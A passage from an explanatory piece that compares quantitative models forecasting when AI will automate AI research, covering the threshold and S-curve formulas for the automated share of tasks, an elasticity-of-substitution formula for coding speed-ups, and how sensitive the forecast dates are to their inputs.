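where η is zero below the threshold and then rises as a power of C/E, with C the current effective compute. AI may therefore contribute only a little just after the threshold, and the model divides people and compute between tasks in the best way. For choosing which experiments to run, there is no threshold at all. AI replaces the weakest researchers first, and the average quality of judgment rises slowly and then faster.

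The group's median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later when it replaced its earlier model with this one, in large part because the new model assumes a smaller speed-up from AI that can do only part of the work. This shift is the most direct evidence available of how much the treatment of partial automation can matter. But the new model also changed other things, and one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, still adds about a year and a half to its median, mainly for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data.

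In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa cut the 33 parameters of that model to eight. The share of AI research tasks that AI can do is

f = 1 / (1 + (H / C)^v)

where C is effective compute, H is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. The share rises along an S-shaped curve and never reaches 100 percent, so the model has no threshold for full automation. Kwa's range for v implies that going from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. By the same formula, going from 20 to 99 percent takes between 3.9 and 10.9 orders of magnitude.

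Software then improves at a rate proportional to

(L / (1 − f))^α

where L is the number of researchers, who all move to the tasks AI can't do. Compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding improvements enter separately. Kwa's inputs put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, because extra labour has diminishing returns and compute does much of the work. Automating half of research therefore speeds up software progress by only 7 to 27 percent, where Davidson's simpler calculation has yearly progress more than doubling. Even at 99 percent automation, the speed-up from labour is between 1.6-fold and fivefold.

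This formula does not require tasks to become automated abruptly. Kwa treats 1/(1 − f) as the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output, so a forecaster can estimate f by measuring that factor. He assumes that f was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, which means AI multiplied output by 1.33 to 2. Of the model's eight parameters, the slowness of automation and the growing difficulty of software research delay his forecast the most. Strongly pessimistic values add more than three years for slowness and about two for difficulty. The model took about 15 hours to build, and its inputs are educated guesses. Kwa thinks that nobody can test it on the years before 2026 because AI automated so little research then.

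In July, METR (2026) dropped the automated share altogether and gave a formula for researchers whom AI makes g times as fast at coding:

increase in output = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. When σ is close to zero, this becomes the augmentation formula, in which a tenfold speed-up on half of the work raises output 1.8-fold. The same speed-up raises output 2.3-fold when σ is 0.5 and 5.5-fold when σ is 2. METR doesn't know the right value for AI research, so it tests a range. Even an unlimited speed-up at coding would only quadruple output if σ is 0.5, but output has no upper limit if σ is above 1. In this calculation, uncertainty about how tasks combine matters more than whether AI is ten or a thousand times as fast as a person.

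### What holds in every version

In all of these models, AI's help with research brings full or nearly full automation closer. The size of the effect varies, and the sharp switch in Davidson's model is one reason it is large there. In all of them, automation also speeds up work most when few tasks are left to automate. Going from 50 to 90 percent automation multiplies the labour on each remaining task by five, and going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. Errors in the thresholds of the last tasks therefore distort the forecast more than errors in those of the first, except where the first tasks trigger the investment boom.

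With mid-range inputs, the transition in AI's abilities takes years, not decades. Davidson's best guess of five years becomes 6.5 with his 30 percent correction, and the pessimistic forecaster's revised curve gives 11. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the rate METR assumes for early 2026, AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of research tasks to 99 percent in roughly 3.5 to ten years. These figures describe what AI could do and exclude the time insurers or hospitals take to start using it.

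Neither the date of the investment boom nor the rule that a slower transition means earlier full automation is robust, because both depend on choices about the curve or on inputs staying independent.

Changing other inputs can shift a forecast more than any of these relaxations. When Davidson lowered the median estimate of the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the forecast date moved almost ten years earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that entering the actual growth of compute and software since 2023 moves the Full Takeoff Model's median forward by roughly a decade. In Kwa's comparison of the models, the parameter that sets whether time horizons grow ever faster could alone shift the AI Futures forecast by 21 years.

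The models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them make automation depend on effective compute. Kwa expects almost any reasonable model to reach a similar result unless growth in compute and research staff slows around 2030, no new architecture appears, and AI companies find nothing else worth spending on. Changing the curve or adding lags doesn't test any of those conditions.
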